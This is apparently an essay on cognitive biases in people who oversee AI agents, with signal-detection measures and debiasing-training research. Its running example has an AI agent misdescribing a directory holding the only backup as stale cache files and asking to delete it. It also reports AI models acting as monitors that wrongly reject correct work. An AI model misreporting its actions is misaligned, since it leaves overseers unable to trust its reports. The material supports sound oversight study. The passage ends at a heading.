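# Can AI Assistants Reduce Human Bias in High-Stakes Oversight Decisions?

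## Cognitive bias, oversight decisions and how to measure help

A cognitive bias is a systematic, predictable departure of human judgment from a stated standard such as logic, probability or accuracy. Psychologists have studied these biases intensively since the 1970s, along with ways of reducing them, called debiasing. This research bears on oversight because many institutions leave the final decision on consequential matters to an overseer, a person with the authority and duty to check, approve, correct or stop what someone or something else has decided or proposed. AI systems now produce much of what overseers check. Other AI systems can help with the checking, but how much their help improves human judgment is an open question.

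Using Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can involve a small and very common oversight decision. Under manual review, a developer must approve each command the agent proposes before it runs. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. In a coding study, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers, who were not told which behaviour the study was measuring, refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment and had less to lose than a developer with a live database, which may explain some of the low refusal rate but does not obviously explain the decline.

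### Four biases in one approval

Suppose a developer is three hours into moving a database when the agent asks permission to delete a directory. The agent describes the contents as stale cache files, but the directory also holds the only backup.

The developer reads the agent's note first, which can lead to anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one meets. Read the Sequences' *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed people a wheel of fortune and then asked them to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 45% among people who saw the wheel stop at 65, and 25% among those who saw it stop at 10. The wheel's number was obviously irrelevant, but the agent's note is usually accurate, so the developer has more reason to start from the note and stay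 close to it.

If the developer looks inside the directory, confirmation bias can shape the search. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) defines this bias as gathering and interpreting evidence in a way that confirms the hypothesis under test. For example, a developer who expects to find only temporary files might see three with "tmp" in their names and stop scrolling.

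Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, describe the sunk cost effect as a greater tendency to continue an endeavour after investing money, effort or time in it, even though the investment can't be recovered. They asked students to imagine running an airline that was developing a plane invisible to radar when a competitor brought out a better one. Of 48 students who read that the project was already 90% complete, 41 would pay to finish it. Of 60 who read about the same plane as a new proposal, 10 would pay for it. In a follow-up, students who had already put money into the project rated its chance of financial success at 41 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 34 among those who hadn't. This second result may be more troubling for oversight, because an overseer who overestimates a project's chance of success will also get its risks wrong, while one who is only reluctant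 to stop can still report them accurately.

Outcome bias occurs when someone later judges an approval by how things turned out instead of by what the overseer knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 undergraduates the case of a physician who went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. The sample was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 people, reproduced the effect. Baron and Hershey note that outcomes can reveal what the decision-maker knew, or how likely similar events are. If a developer approves fifty of an agent's commands unread and all fifty prove harmless, that is evidence that the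 agent is fairly reliable, but not that the developer would have noticed a bad command.

People are also prone to automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output, or the absence of a warning from it, instead of checking for themselves.

### Bias against what standard?

To call a judgment biased, we have to say what the right judgment would have been. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, usually took this standard from probability theory. In one experiment, people read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from 100 professionals, and estimated how likely each person was to be an engineer. One group believed that the 100 consisted of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers; the other believed the reverse. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the odds of "engineer" should be (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, times as high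 in the first group. The two groups gave essentially the same answers. Tversky and Kahneman thought that mental shortcuts, or heuristics, are "quite useful" but sometimes produce severe, systematic errors.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that researchers see such errors too readily. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), he writes that a statistical rule is not automatically the right norm for every situation, and that researchers sometimes mistake random error for systematic error. He also cites a literature search by Hal Arkes and colleagues that found little evidence that violating logical rules harms people's health, wealth or happiness, though he grants that a lack of evidence does not prove there is no harm. In *The rationality wars* (2024), he sets out an alternative, ecological rationality, which judges a shortcut by how well it works in the environment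 where people use it.

The objection is strong here. If nearly every command is safe, a sensible person would approve roughly 97% of them, and reading each one closely would take hours for very little benefit. The 13.6% figure does suggest a problem, because the right answer was known in that case. Where a record shows which items were sound and which were flawed, accuracy on those items can serve as the standard, without anyone having to settle whether a tired developer should follow Bayes' rule.

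Without such a record, the label "biased" is much less reliable. Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched 14 developers program with AI tools, divided the sessions into 2,013 actions and coded 48.8% of them as biased. Among actions that involved the AI, the share was 56.4%. The coders had no answer key and relied on what the developers did and said aloud. A developer who takes a suggestion and moves on may be giving in to what Zhou and colleagues call "instant gratification", or may have judged correctly that the suggestion was good enough.

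### Four things an assistant can do

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviews 100 experiments on reducing bias and sorts them by mechanism. Thirty-two tried to change the person through training, warnings or feedback. Sixty-two changed the procedure by restructuring the decision or presenting the information differently, and six did both. (The review uses "debiasing" only for changing the person, but the term can cover both.) None of the 100 experiments compared the two approaches directly, so they don't show which works better.

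An AI assistant can coach the developer on practice cases with hidden backups, or it can leave the developer's habits alone and list the directory's contents before showing the agent's note. It can also supply an answer, such as "refuse this command", or replace the person. Anthropic replaced the person for many Claude Code users when it made an automated check the default. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, including 800 that testers had approved, while the testers caught only 6 that it let through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

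These forms of help fail in different ways. Coaching might improve the overseer's judgment even after the assistant is switched off, whereas a change of procedure works only while it is in force. A recommendation passes on the assistant's mistakes along with its knowledge, and the overseer has to tell them apart, often with no more information than before. Replacing the overseer removes the human check along with the human bias. A study that reports that "AI help improved decisions" without saying which form of help it tested therefore leaves out important information.

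### Sensitivity and threshold

The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), defines oversight as effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that effective oversight depends on detecting errors reliably, and propose analysing this detection with signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task.

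The theory needs two numbers. The hit rate H is the share of flawed items that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound items that the overseer flags by mistake. From these come two measures:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In this model, every item arouses some suspicion, and flawed items arouse more on average. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the average suspicion for flawed items and the average for sound ones. The criterion, c, is the level of suspicion at which the overseer flags an item. An overseer with a positive c is reluctant to flag, and one with a negative c is quick to flag.

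Take an invented overseer whose hit rate rises from 60% to 80% after an assistant arrives, while false alarms rise from 10% to 25%.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| With assistant | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.84 | −0.67 | 1.52 | −0.08 |

d′ has hardly changed, so the overseer is no better at telling flawed items from sound ones and is just flagging more of both. An instruction to be more suspicious might have had the same effect. A reader who saw only the hit rate would mistake this for a large improvement.

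More suspicion can still be worth having, depending on how common flaws are and what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the rule for the best threshold. In the terms used here, the overseer should flag an item when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a flawed item as from a sound one, where

$$\beta^* = \frac{\Pr(\text{sound})}{\Pr(\text{flawed})} \cdot \frac{V_{CR} + C_{FA}}{V_{H} + C_{M}}$$

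V_CR and V_H are the values of correctly passing a sound item and of catching a flawed one, and C_FA and C_M are the losses from a false alarm and a miss. Suppose 20 commands in 1,000 are dangerous. The overseer in the table goes from 12 catches and 98 false alarms to 16 catches and 245 false alarms. The four extra catches come with 147 more false alarms, so the trade is good only if turning a miss into a catch is worth more than avoiding about 37 false alarms. That may well be true when the dangerous command would delete a backup, but not when it would only give a file a bad name.

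Anthropic's published tester results include a hit rate of 13.6% but no false-alarm rate, so d′ can't be calculated from them. If the testers refused safe commands 3% of the time, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts of all kinds, d′ would be about 0.8. If they refused safe commands 13.6% of the time, d′ would be zero, meaning their refusals were unrelated to danger. The automated check's 89% is also missing a false-alarm rate.

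A high hit rate can hide many wrongful rejections, as an experiment with AI models in the overseer's role shows. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models accept or reject recommendations, each with an account of how it had been checked, and varied how detailed the accounts were. The models caught at least 99% of the planted errors at every level of detail. But as the accounts grew longer, the most susceptible model's wrongful rejections of correct work rose from 58% to 96%, so that it was rejecting almost everything.

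People shift their thresholds too. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. One group worked alone, three had an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time, with or without further aids, and one had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. The threshold for saying "present" was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups with a recommendation than in the group working alone, while the group that only explored did not differ significantly from it. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, which may be too strong, because people working alone started well on the cautious side and a small move toward the middle need not do harm. Still, the recommendation changed which mistakes people made, and comparing accuracy alone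 would not have shown this.

Real reviews contain few flawed items, so an overseer may catch all of them. Catching three out of three gives a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of flawed items, with the same adjustment for false alarms, so three out of three becomes 3.5/4.

### When the assistant is right, and when it is wrong

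Sensitivity and threshold describe the overseer's judgments without regard to what the assistant advised. A second measure splits the cases by whether the advice was correct:

$$A = p \cdot a_R + (1 - p) \cdot a_W$$

A is the person's accuracy with help, and p is the share of cases the assistant gets right. The person's accuracy is a_R on those cases and a_W on the rest.

A person working alone might be 70% accurate, both on cases the assistant gets right and on cases it gets wrong. With the assistant, the person is 90% accurate when the assistant is right and 40% accurate when it is wrong. If the assistant is right in a share p of cases, the 20-point gain and the 30-point loss cancel when 20p = 30(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6. An assistant that is right less than 60% of the time therefore makes this person less accurate. In general, the break-even point is (a₀ − a_W)/(a_R − a_W), where a₀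 is the person's accuracy alone, and a_R and a_W are the person's accuracy with the assistant when it is right and when it is wrong.

The same numbers also limit how accurate the assistant can be before adding the person lowers accuracy, at least where the assistant's advice could stand as the decision. Assisted accuracy here is 0.4 + 0.5p, which falls below the assistant's own accuracy, p, once p passes 0.8. This pair therefore achieves complementarity, meaning that person and AI together beat either one alone, only while the assistant is right between 60% and 80% of the time. That range would widen if the person lost less accuracy when the advice is bad, but not if the assistant improved.

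The drop from 70% to 40% is over-reliance, which means doing worse with the assistant than alone because the assistant is wrong. Under-reliance means failing to improve when the assistant is right. Measuring either requires knowing the person's unaided accuracy on the same kind of case, since the cases that fool the assistant may also be hard for people. Someone who would have scored 50% alone on those cases, and scores 40% with the assistant, loses ten points to bad advice, not thirty.

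### What "reliably" requires

An assistant that weakens anchoring in one experiment has not yet shown that it reduces bias reliably. The gain would also have to extend to other biases, carry over to other tasks, including real work unlike the experiment, and last over time. A display that hides the agent's note until later, for example, does nothing to counter sunk-cost bias from the three hours already spent. Korteling and colleagues treat two weeks as the minimum delay for testing whether an effect lasts, though they concede that this is not long for practical purposes. If the assistant stays switched on, its help must also still work after months of routine use, when the overseer is no longer curious about it.

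The remaining condition is that there is no serious loss when the assistant is wrong, and average accuracy can hide a failure to meet it. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the person in the example scores 87.5% overall, far above the original 70%. But in the 5% of cases where the assistant is wrong, their accuracy falls from 70% to 40%. If the assistant screens an agent's commands, those cases include the deletions it wrongly passed as safe.

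## How debiasing training works and how long its effects last

Coaching is the only form of help whose benefit could last after people stop using the assistant, and psychologists tried it without AI for decades. In his 1982 chapter *Debiasing*, Baruch Fischhoff compared early attempts to destructive testing, in which engineers learn where they can trust a design by loading it until it breaks. A bias that survives every attempt to remove it is robust, while a successful attempt improves people's judgment.

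Fischhoff proposed four training procedures, each more demanding than the last. A trainer can warn people that a bias exists, tell them which way it pushes their judgments, give them feedback on judgments they have just made, or add extended coaching and techniques for avoiding the error. A trainer could warn the developer reading an agent's note about "stale cache files" that people cling to first descriptions, or explain that the note makes the directory seem safer than it is. Feedback would require practice deletions with known answers, and extended training would require many of them, plus a habit to rehearse, such as listing a directory before reading what the agent wrote about it. All four procedures try to equip the person rather than change the task, a distinction that Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) trace to Fischhoff.

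Warnings are easy to give, but on their own they have done little to reduce bias. *A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978) reports eight experiments on people's confidence in their own judgments. Almost everyone was overconfident, even after a warning that the tasks were difficult. A likely reason is that people don't learn from a warning how large their error is or how to correct it. People also tend to think they are less biased than their peers (the bias blind spot), so they can easily assume a general warning is about someone else.

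### Considering the opposite

Consider-the-opposite is a specific instruction to think about possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases in social judgment share one cause, the failure to think about such possibilities. If they were right, getting people to do so should reduce bias in quite different tasks.

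Lord and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether considering the opposite possibility reduces bias. One looked at how people take in new evidence on a social issue, and the other at how people test an impression of someone's personality. In both, the researchers told some participants to consider the opposite, gave others materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, and told a comparison group to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did in both experiments.

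That comparison makes it unlikely that people were just trying harder or trying to please the experimenter, since those told to be fair had at least as much reason to do both. Telling people to be fair gives them nothing to change if they already believe they are being fair. But the developer can investigate a specific question such as "What would I expect to see if this directory held the only backup?"

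Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) caution in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* that the method can backfire, because listing too much counterevidence can also bias a decision. People also have to remember to use the method. Lord and colleagues supplied the prompt themselves, so their result doesn't tell us whether the same people would have asked themselves the question unprompted a month later.

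### Inside a training game

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, a computer game meant to build such habits in about an hour. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded the work after identifying biases that affect intelligence analysis. The player searches for a missing neighbour and clears her of criminal activity. The game targets confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the fundamental attribution error (attributing someone's behaviour to their character when the situation may explain it).

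Each of the three levels follows the same cycle:

1. The player makes decisions on limited evidence, such as how to test a suspicion or what to conclude from a character's behaviour. The designers wrote these situations to draw out the biases.
2. When the level ends, experts appear on screen to explain each bias and give examples.
3. The player estimates how biased their own decisions were.
4. The game shows the player how biased those decisions actually were.
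5. The player makes practice judgments and gets immediate feedback before moving on.

The game teaches techniques such as looking for alternative explanations and changing only one thing at a time when testing a cause. Players practise on only five confirmation-bias problems. Steps 3 and 4 are probably the hardest to reproduce in a lecture, because players commit to an estimate of their own bias before seeing their score.

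The comparison group watched a 30-minute video in which a narrator defined the same three biases and suggested ways to avoid them, and actors committed them. Viewers got no practice or personal feedback. A second experiment used a new game and video on anchoring, social projection (assuming that others think and feel as you do) and representativeness (judging how probable something is by how typical it looks). Players of the new game who gave biased answers during practice got extra questions, up to 16 in all.

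### What remained after two or three months

Morewedge and colleagues scored bias from 0 to 100 before training, immediately afterwards, and in an online follow-up. The follow-up took place after eight weeks in the first experiment and twelve in the second. In the first experiment, 243 people completed the laboratory session and 196 completed the follow-up. In the second, 238 completed the session and 192 the follow-up. The share of the training effect retained is the reduction in bias at follow-up divided by the reduction immediately after training.

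| Training | Reduction at once | Reduction at follow-up | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, game | 46.25% | 34.76% (8 weeks) | 75% |
| Experiment 1, video | 18.60% | 20.10% (8 weeks) | 108% |
| Experiment 2, game | 31.94% | 23.57% (12 weeks) | 74% |
| Experiment 2, video | 25.70% | 19.20% (12 weeks) | 75% |

Keeping three quarters of the effect for two or three months is a good result for an hour of training. But we should be careful about reading these shares as a measure of memory, because the 108% figure would then mean that people kept learning from the video after it ended, which is unlikely. Some participants had dropped out by the follow-up, and the rest were taking the test for the third time. Neither experiment had an untrained group, so we can't tell how much people would have improved from repeated testing alone.

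The gap between the game and video groups is more reliable evidence, because both groups took the same tests. In the first experiment, the gap shrank from about 28 percentage points to 15 after eight weeks, a loss of roughly half the game's advantage. In the second, it shrank from 6 points to 4, and the later difference fell just short of statistical significance. The gap doesn't show how much feedback alone helped, because the game also took twice as long as the video and taught more rules.

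The game's effects also faded at different rates for different biases. Measured in standard deviations, its effect on the bias blind spot barely declined, from 0.98 to 0.89, while its effect on confirmation bias fell from 1.09 to 0.58. The confirmation bias test covered six forms of the bias, three of which the game taught. After eight weeks, the effect on the taught forms had dropped from 0.78 to 0.24, but the effect on the untaught forms had dropped only from 0.79 to 0.65. This is the opposite of what one would expect if people were gradually forgetting what the game had taught them. However, the final scores on the two sets did not differ significantly once Morewedge and colleagues adjusted for the starting scores, so the pattern may be partly noise.

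The anchoring results are weaker still. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people answer the questions on a scale consistently, was only 0.52 to 0.62 for the anchoring scale. Korteling and colleagues consider the anchoring results meaningless. That seems a little harsh, because anchoring scores did fall after both the game and the video, and random noise in a test usually hides a difference between averages instead of creating one. But if the questions don't measure the same thing, it is hard to say what the lower scores mean. This uncertainty matters for the developer, whose first problem was the agent's note.

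Knowing more about a bias also did not always mean being less prone to it. Immediately after the first experiment, video viewers scored 69 out of 100 on recognising biases and telling them apart, while game players scored 59, although the game had reduced bias much more. *Mitigating Bias Blind Spot via a Serious Video Game*, by Bessarabova and colleagues, describes three experiments with another game, in which players' knowledge of the bias blind spot had declined by eight weeks while the bias itself kept falling. An organisation that certifies its overseers with a quiz on definitions is therefore testing knowledge that can change without a matching change in their judgment.

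### Twelve papers and one long afternoon

Korteling and colleagues looked for every study that followed up debiasing for at least two weeks or tested its effect on real behaviour outside the training. Of the 52 articles they screened, 12 qualified. Eleven of the 12 tested games or videos, most of them on the same six biases as the two experiments above, and none had a follow-up longer than 12 weeks. Only one tested real behaviour outside the training. Sunk cost and outcome bias, which both matter a great deal in oversight, were each tested in a single experiment.

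The games usually reduced bias more than the videos did, but not always. Korteling and colleagues describe two experiments by Rhodes and colleagues. The first compared five games with a video on the same biases and with an unrelated video. After eight weeks, four of the games had reduced bias more than the bias video had. In the second experiment, no game was ahead of the bias video after twelve weeks. In the first experiment, people who watched the unrelated video were also less biased at eight weeks than right after watching it, which suggests that taking the tests reduces bias somewhat, though the games reduced it more.

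Korteling and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence that such training will substantially help people in real life, and they call for follow-ups of at least a year. They suspect that trainees learn a "trick" for a certain kind of problem while the underlying tendency, which they trace to the way the brain evolved and processes information, remains. They may well be right about the tendency, but a trick could be enough for oversight. A developer who always lists a directory before approving its deletion is protected even if the agent's note still anchors them, as long as they recognise when to use the habit.

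Of the 12 papers, only the study by Aczel and colleagues tested neither a game nor a video, and its results were discouraging. They gave 100 Hungarian students about three hours of group training on ten biases and left another 54 untrained. For some biases, students got only awareness training, which was an explanation, a real-life example and advice on avoiding the error. For the others, they also got analogical training, in which they compared stories that looked different until they found the bias the stories shared, recalled or imagined making the same mistake themselves, and planned what they would do next time. The trained students were in two groups, and the biases that got only awareness training in one group got both kinds in the other.

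Four weeks later, Aczel and colleagues found an improvement only on a combined score for four statistical biases, such as ignoring sample size. The analogical group scored significantly better than the untrained students, but the awareness group did not. They detected no improvement in anchoring, sunk cost, outcome bias, framing or overconfidence. With one question per bias and about 50 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but its results make a large one unlikely, at least for training that covers ten biases in a single afternoon.

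### The average across 54 trials

Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) give a much broader estimate in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*. They found 54 randomised controlled trials of debiasing training in education, with 10,941 participants. They combined 160 effects from 41 of these trials and estimated an average benefit of g = 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39).

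Hedges' g is the difference between the trained and untrained averages, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size. If both groups' scores follow normal curves of equal width, the chance that a randomly chosen trained student shows less bias than a randomly chosen untrained one is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For g = 0.26 this gives about 57%, and the confidence interval runs from 54% to 61%. Useless training would give 50%. So the training helps on average, but if we knew only that one student of a pair had taken it, we would have a hard time guessing which from their answers.

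Even this modest figure may be too high. Swaryandini and colleagues judged every trial to have an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning flaws in its design or reporting that could distort its result. They also saw some risk that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished, and they leave open whether students applied the training outside the classroom.

Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, said in a University of Queensland press release (2025) that practice and feedback are more effective than lessons that only explain bias. This is a stronger claim than that of the article, whose abstract calls for more research to identify the most effective teaching methods. Noetel's claim does fit the older evidence. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a post about the review by members of the team, reports that overconfidence, which had persisted despite Fischhoff and Slovic's warnings, responded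 well to training with good feedback.

The post also describes confirmation bias as "almost impossible to budge" through education, which is hard to reconcile with the large drop among players of *Missing*. The discrepancy may be partly because Morewedge and colleagues compared people's scores with their own earlier scores, while the trials in the review compared trained students with a control group. A before-and-after comparison attributes all improvement to the training, including any that comes from familiarity with the test.

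### A semester of critical thinking

Some researchers have followed trainees for longer. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* found that high school students were still less prone to causal illusions (seeing a cause where there is none) six months after a lesson on them. The follow-up task differed from the earlier one in set-up and content. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) has the longest follow-up. It reports that an undergraduate class reduced four biases by more than 0.80 standard deviations and that the effects lasted at least 16 months.

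The class taught five rules, each in two stages. The teacher began with a case so easy that students would propose the rule themselves. The easy case for opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative one gives up, was someone who opens the first of three envelopes, finds $5, and takes it without looking in the others. Once students had committed to the rule, the teacher gave them a rhyme to help them remember it. The rhyme for regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, was "If something impresses, it probably regresses". For the rest of the semester, students worked on harder cases with the rules mixed together, so they had to notice which one applied. When a student missed a rule, the teacher pointed to the easy case the student had already accepted.

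Bishop and colleagues compared 113 students in two of these classes with 284 in three other introductory philosophy classes. Students read a statement of facts and a conclusion, then rated how much reason the facts gave to accept the conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). In the sunk-cost question, they rated how much reason Sam's non-refundable $500 deposit on a beach house gave him to go there, when he now realised he would enjoy the mountains far more. The trained students' average rating fell from 5.37 to 1.41 over the semester, while the comparison group's hardly changed, from 5.53 to 5.55. The trained students' ratings also fell sharply for opportunity cost, regression, and inferring a cause from a correlation. Their ratings for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely, did not fall, but they were already close to 2 before the class began.

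Sixteen months later, 28 of the trained students and 66 of the others answered new questions on the same rules. The gaps below are for these 94 students, and the standardised figures are calculated from the published averages.

| Bias | Gap at end of class (points) | Gap after 16 months (points) | Gap after 16 months (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause from correlation | 1.94 | 1.59 | 0.97 |
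| Ignoring regression | 2.82 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| Sunk cost | 3.84 | 2.31 | 1.32 |
| Opportunity cost | 3.06 | 2.63 | 1.52 |

Bishop and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.83 to 1.06 for these students, but they analyzed all three rounds of testing together, so these figures partly reflect how well students did at the end of the class. At 16 months alone, the effect size is below 0.80 for regression and well above 0.80 for sunk cost and opportunity cost. If a trained student and an untrained student were paired at random, the trained student would show less bias 67% to 86% of the time, depending on the rule, compared with 57% in the meta-analysis.

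Bishop and colleagues used two reasonably good arguments to check whether the students had become better at telling good arguments from bad (a change in sensitivity) or had simply come to doubt everything (a change in threshold). One question described a law followed by a 3% fall in crime, and a second version added that crime fell by only 1% in similar countries without the law. Before the class, both groups found the law's success slightly more convincing without the comparison. Afterwards, the trained students rated the version without the comparison 2.73 and the version with it 3.97, so they had learned to tell the two apart. They may also have become somewhat more suspicious in general. At 16 months, they rated the good argument about opportunity costs 0.7 points lower than the other students did, though a gap half that size had existed before the class.

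### Why the class did so much better than the average trial

Selection can't account for most of the gain by the end of the semester. Students chose their own classes, but the two groups started with similar scores and only the trained group improved. Selection is a bigger worry at 16 months, when about three quarters of each group had dropped out. Before the training, the 28 trained students who came back had already rated the sunk-cost question 0.8 points lower than the returning comparison students, a difference about a third the size of the final gap.

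The test probably explains a good deal more. All the questions had the same format, and the invitation to the last round came from the researchers, one of whom had taught the class, so students would have had a fair idea of which course to think back to. The sunk-cost question also comes close to asking directly whether money already spent is a reason to continue. Arkes and Blumer's airline problem instead asked people to decide whether to spend more, and someone could give the right answer about Sam's deposit and still pay to finish the plane.

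The correct answer to the opportunity-cost question is also open to dispute. Students read that signing a contract will cost a company $50,000 more than it brings in, and the approved answer is that this is at best a weak reason not to sign, because every alternative might be worse. Many reasonable people would assume that the company could decline and lose nothing. The gap at 16 months was largest for opportunity cost, and at least some of it may exist because students learned which assumption their teacher preferred.

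The remaining factor is the amount of training. Aczel and colleagues also taught students about sunk cost and tested it with a single question, but their three-hour session on ten biases had no detectable effect after four weeks. The semester of mixed practice on five rules had a large effect after 16 months, and the additional practice on fewer topics could plausibly explain the difference. The game experiments offer only limited support for this explanation. Korteling and colleagues found that playing twice beat playing once in three of four papers, but in two of those the benefit appeared only for confirmation bias. More time also isn't always necessary, since an hour spent on *Missing* had a large effect.

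A fair test would randomly assign students to an hour or a semester of training on the same rules, then have strangers test them a year later with problems in an unfamiliar format. Until someone runs that test, it is reasonable to think that the effect lasted because the training was long, and that much of its size came from how closely the test matched the teaching. Bishop and colleagues describe the class as expensive and think the extended practice and feedback were probably important to its success. An AI tutor could provide both far more cheaply, but neither the class nor the games used one. A person taught the class, and the games used fixed lessons and questions.

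## Whether debiasing carries over to new problems and professional work

Overseers at work rarely meet problems in the familiar format of the tests that Bishop's students took. Psychologists use the term "transfer" for applying a lesson to problems unlike those in the training. Transfer is near when the test resembles the training, and far when the setting, format and subject all differ and nothing reminds the person of the training. An example of far transfer is a developer who learns about anchoring from quiz questions and, a month later with a deadline approaching, applies the lesson by distrusting an agent's note about "stale cache files".

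### Noticing that a lesson applies

The developer has to notice that the lesson applies to the note, and then work out what the lesson requires. Psychologists separated these two steps with a puzzle about a tumour. A doctor can destroy the tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to do this will also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

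Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked students how to destroy a tumor with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. Some students first read a story about a general who can't send his whole army down one mined road to a fortress, so he splits it into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. In one experiment, they told students that the story might contain a hint. Of the 47 who had read it, 76% proposed converging rays, compared with 8% of the 50 who had read no story.

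People did much worse when nobody mentioned the connection. Pedone and colleagues (2001), looking back at this line of experiments, put the success rate at about 10% without a story, about 30% with a story and no hint, and roughly 50 points higher once people got the hint. If the hint makes everyone notice the link, the share of people who noticed it unprompted, among those the story could help, is

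$$\frac{0.30 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} \approx 0.29$$

So most people who could use the answer didn't think of it, even though they had read it only minutes before. Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and found that, without a hint, people who had read the story did no better than people who hadn't. Bauernschmidt compares the task to prospective memory, which is remembering to do something planned, like posting a letter on the way home.

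Working out the general's plan oneself is not enough either. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 22 of 45 students thought of dividing the army themselves, but only 9 of those 22 then suggested converging rays, even though they had been told that the first problem might help with the second.

Kahneman was pessimistic about debiasing for much the same reason. In a 2018 interview quoted in PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, he conceded that very long training might help people reason when something cues them to, but added, "Unfortunately, the world doesn't provide cues."

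### A telephone survey about sport

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, measured how much a cue affects people's use of statistical reasoning. They asked students why a businesswoman who has a superb first meal at a restaurant usually finds later meals there disappointing. A statistical answer is that one meal is a small sample, and she was probably lucky the first time. Only about 5% of students who had taken no statistics course answered this way. In a second version, a businessman in Japan chooses his meals by dropping a pencil on a menu he can't read. The pencil makes the role of chance obvious, and 50% of the untrained students gave a statistical answer. They evidently had some grasp of the idea but rarely thought to use it without a cue.

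The same researchers then tested the effect of a whole course without giving students any cue. They phoned 193 men from an introductory statistics class at the University of Michigan, a random half in the first week of the semester and the other half in the last week. The caller said she was surveying students' opinions on sport, and none of the students suspected otherwise. After some real opinion questions, she asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. The share of students who gave a statistical explanation rose from 16% in the first week to 37% in the last. On a question about early-season batting averages, it rose from 50% to 70%. The course had no effect on two other questions, one about tie-breakers in squash and one about a study of married athletes, and Fong and colleagues couldn't explain why.

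This is a well-designed test of far transfer. The researchers randomly chose when to call each student, so the two halves should have been alike at the start, and a phone call about baseball is very different from a statistics exam. But the students were still taking the course, so the test provides little evidence about how long the effect would last.

Fong and Nisbett (1991) examined whether training effects last after a delay in *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning*. They argued that people have abstract statistical rules, that training improves their use of these rules, and that the improvement hardly depends on the subject matter of the training. Ploger and Wilson (1991) replied in *Statistical Reasoning* that the improvement was statistically significant but most college students still did not apply the training to the example problems.

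The phone survey shows how both sides can be right. The course more than doubled the share of good answers about the Rookie of the Year, yet 63% of students still explained his decline without mentioning chance. An institution whose overseers review thousands of items would benefit greatly if they spotted a certain kind of error twice as often, but it could not rely on any one overseer to spot a particular error.

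Much longer training may work better. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, report large effects of graduate training in psychology and medicine, though such training would be impractical if the only goal were to debias someone.

### The Challenger decision in disguise

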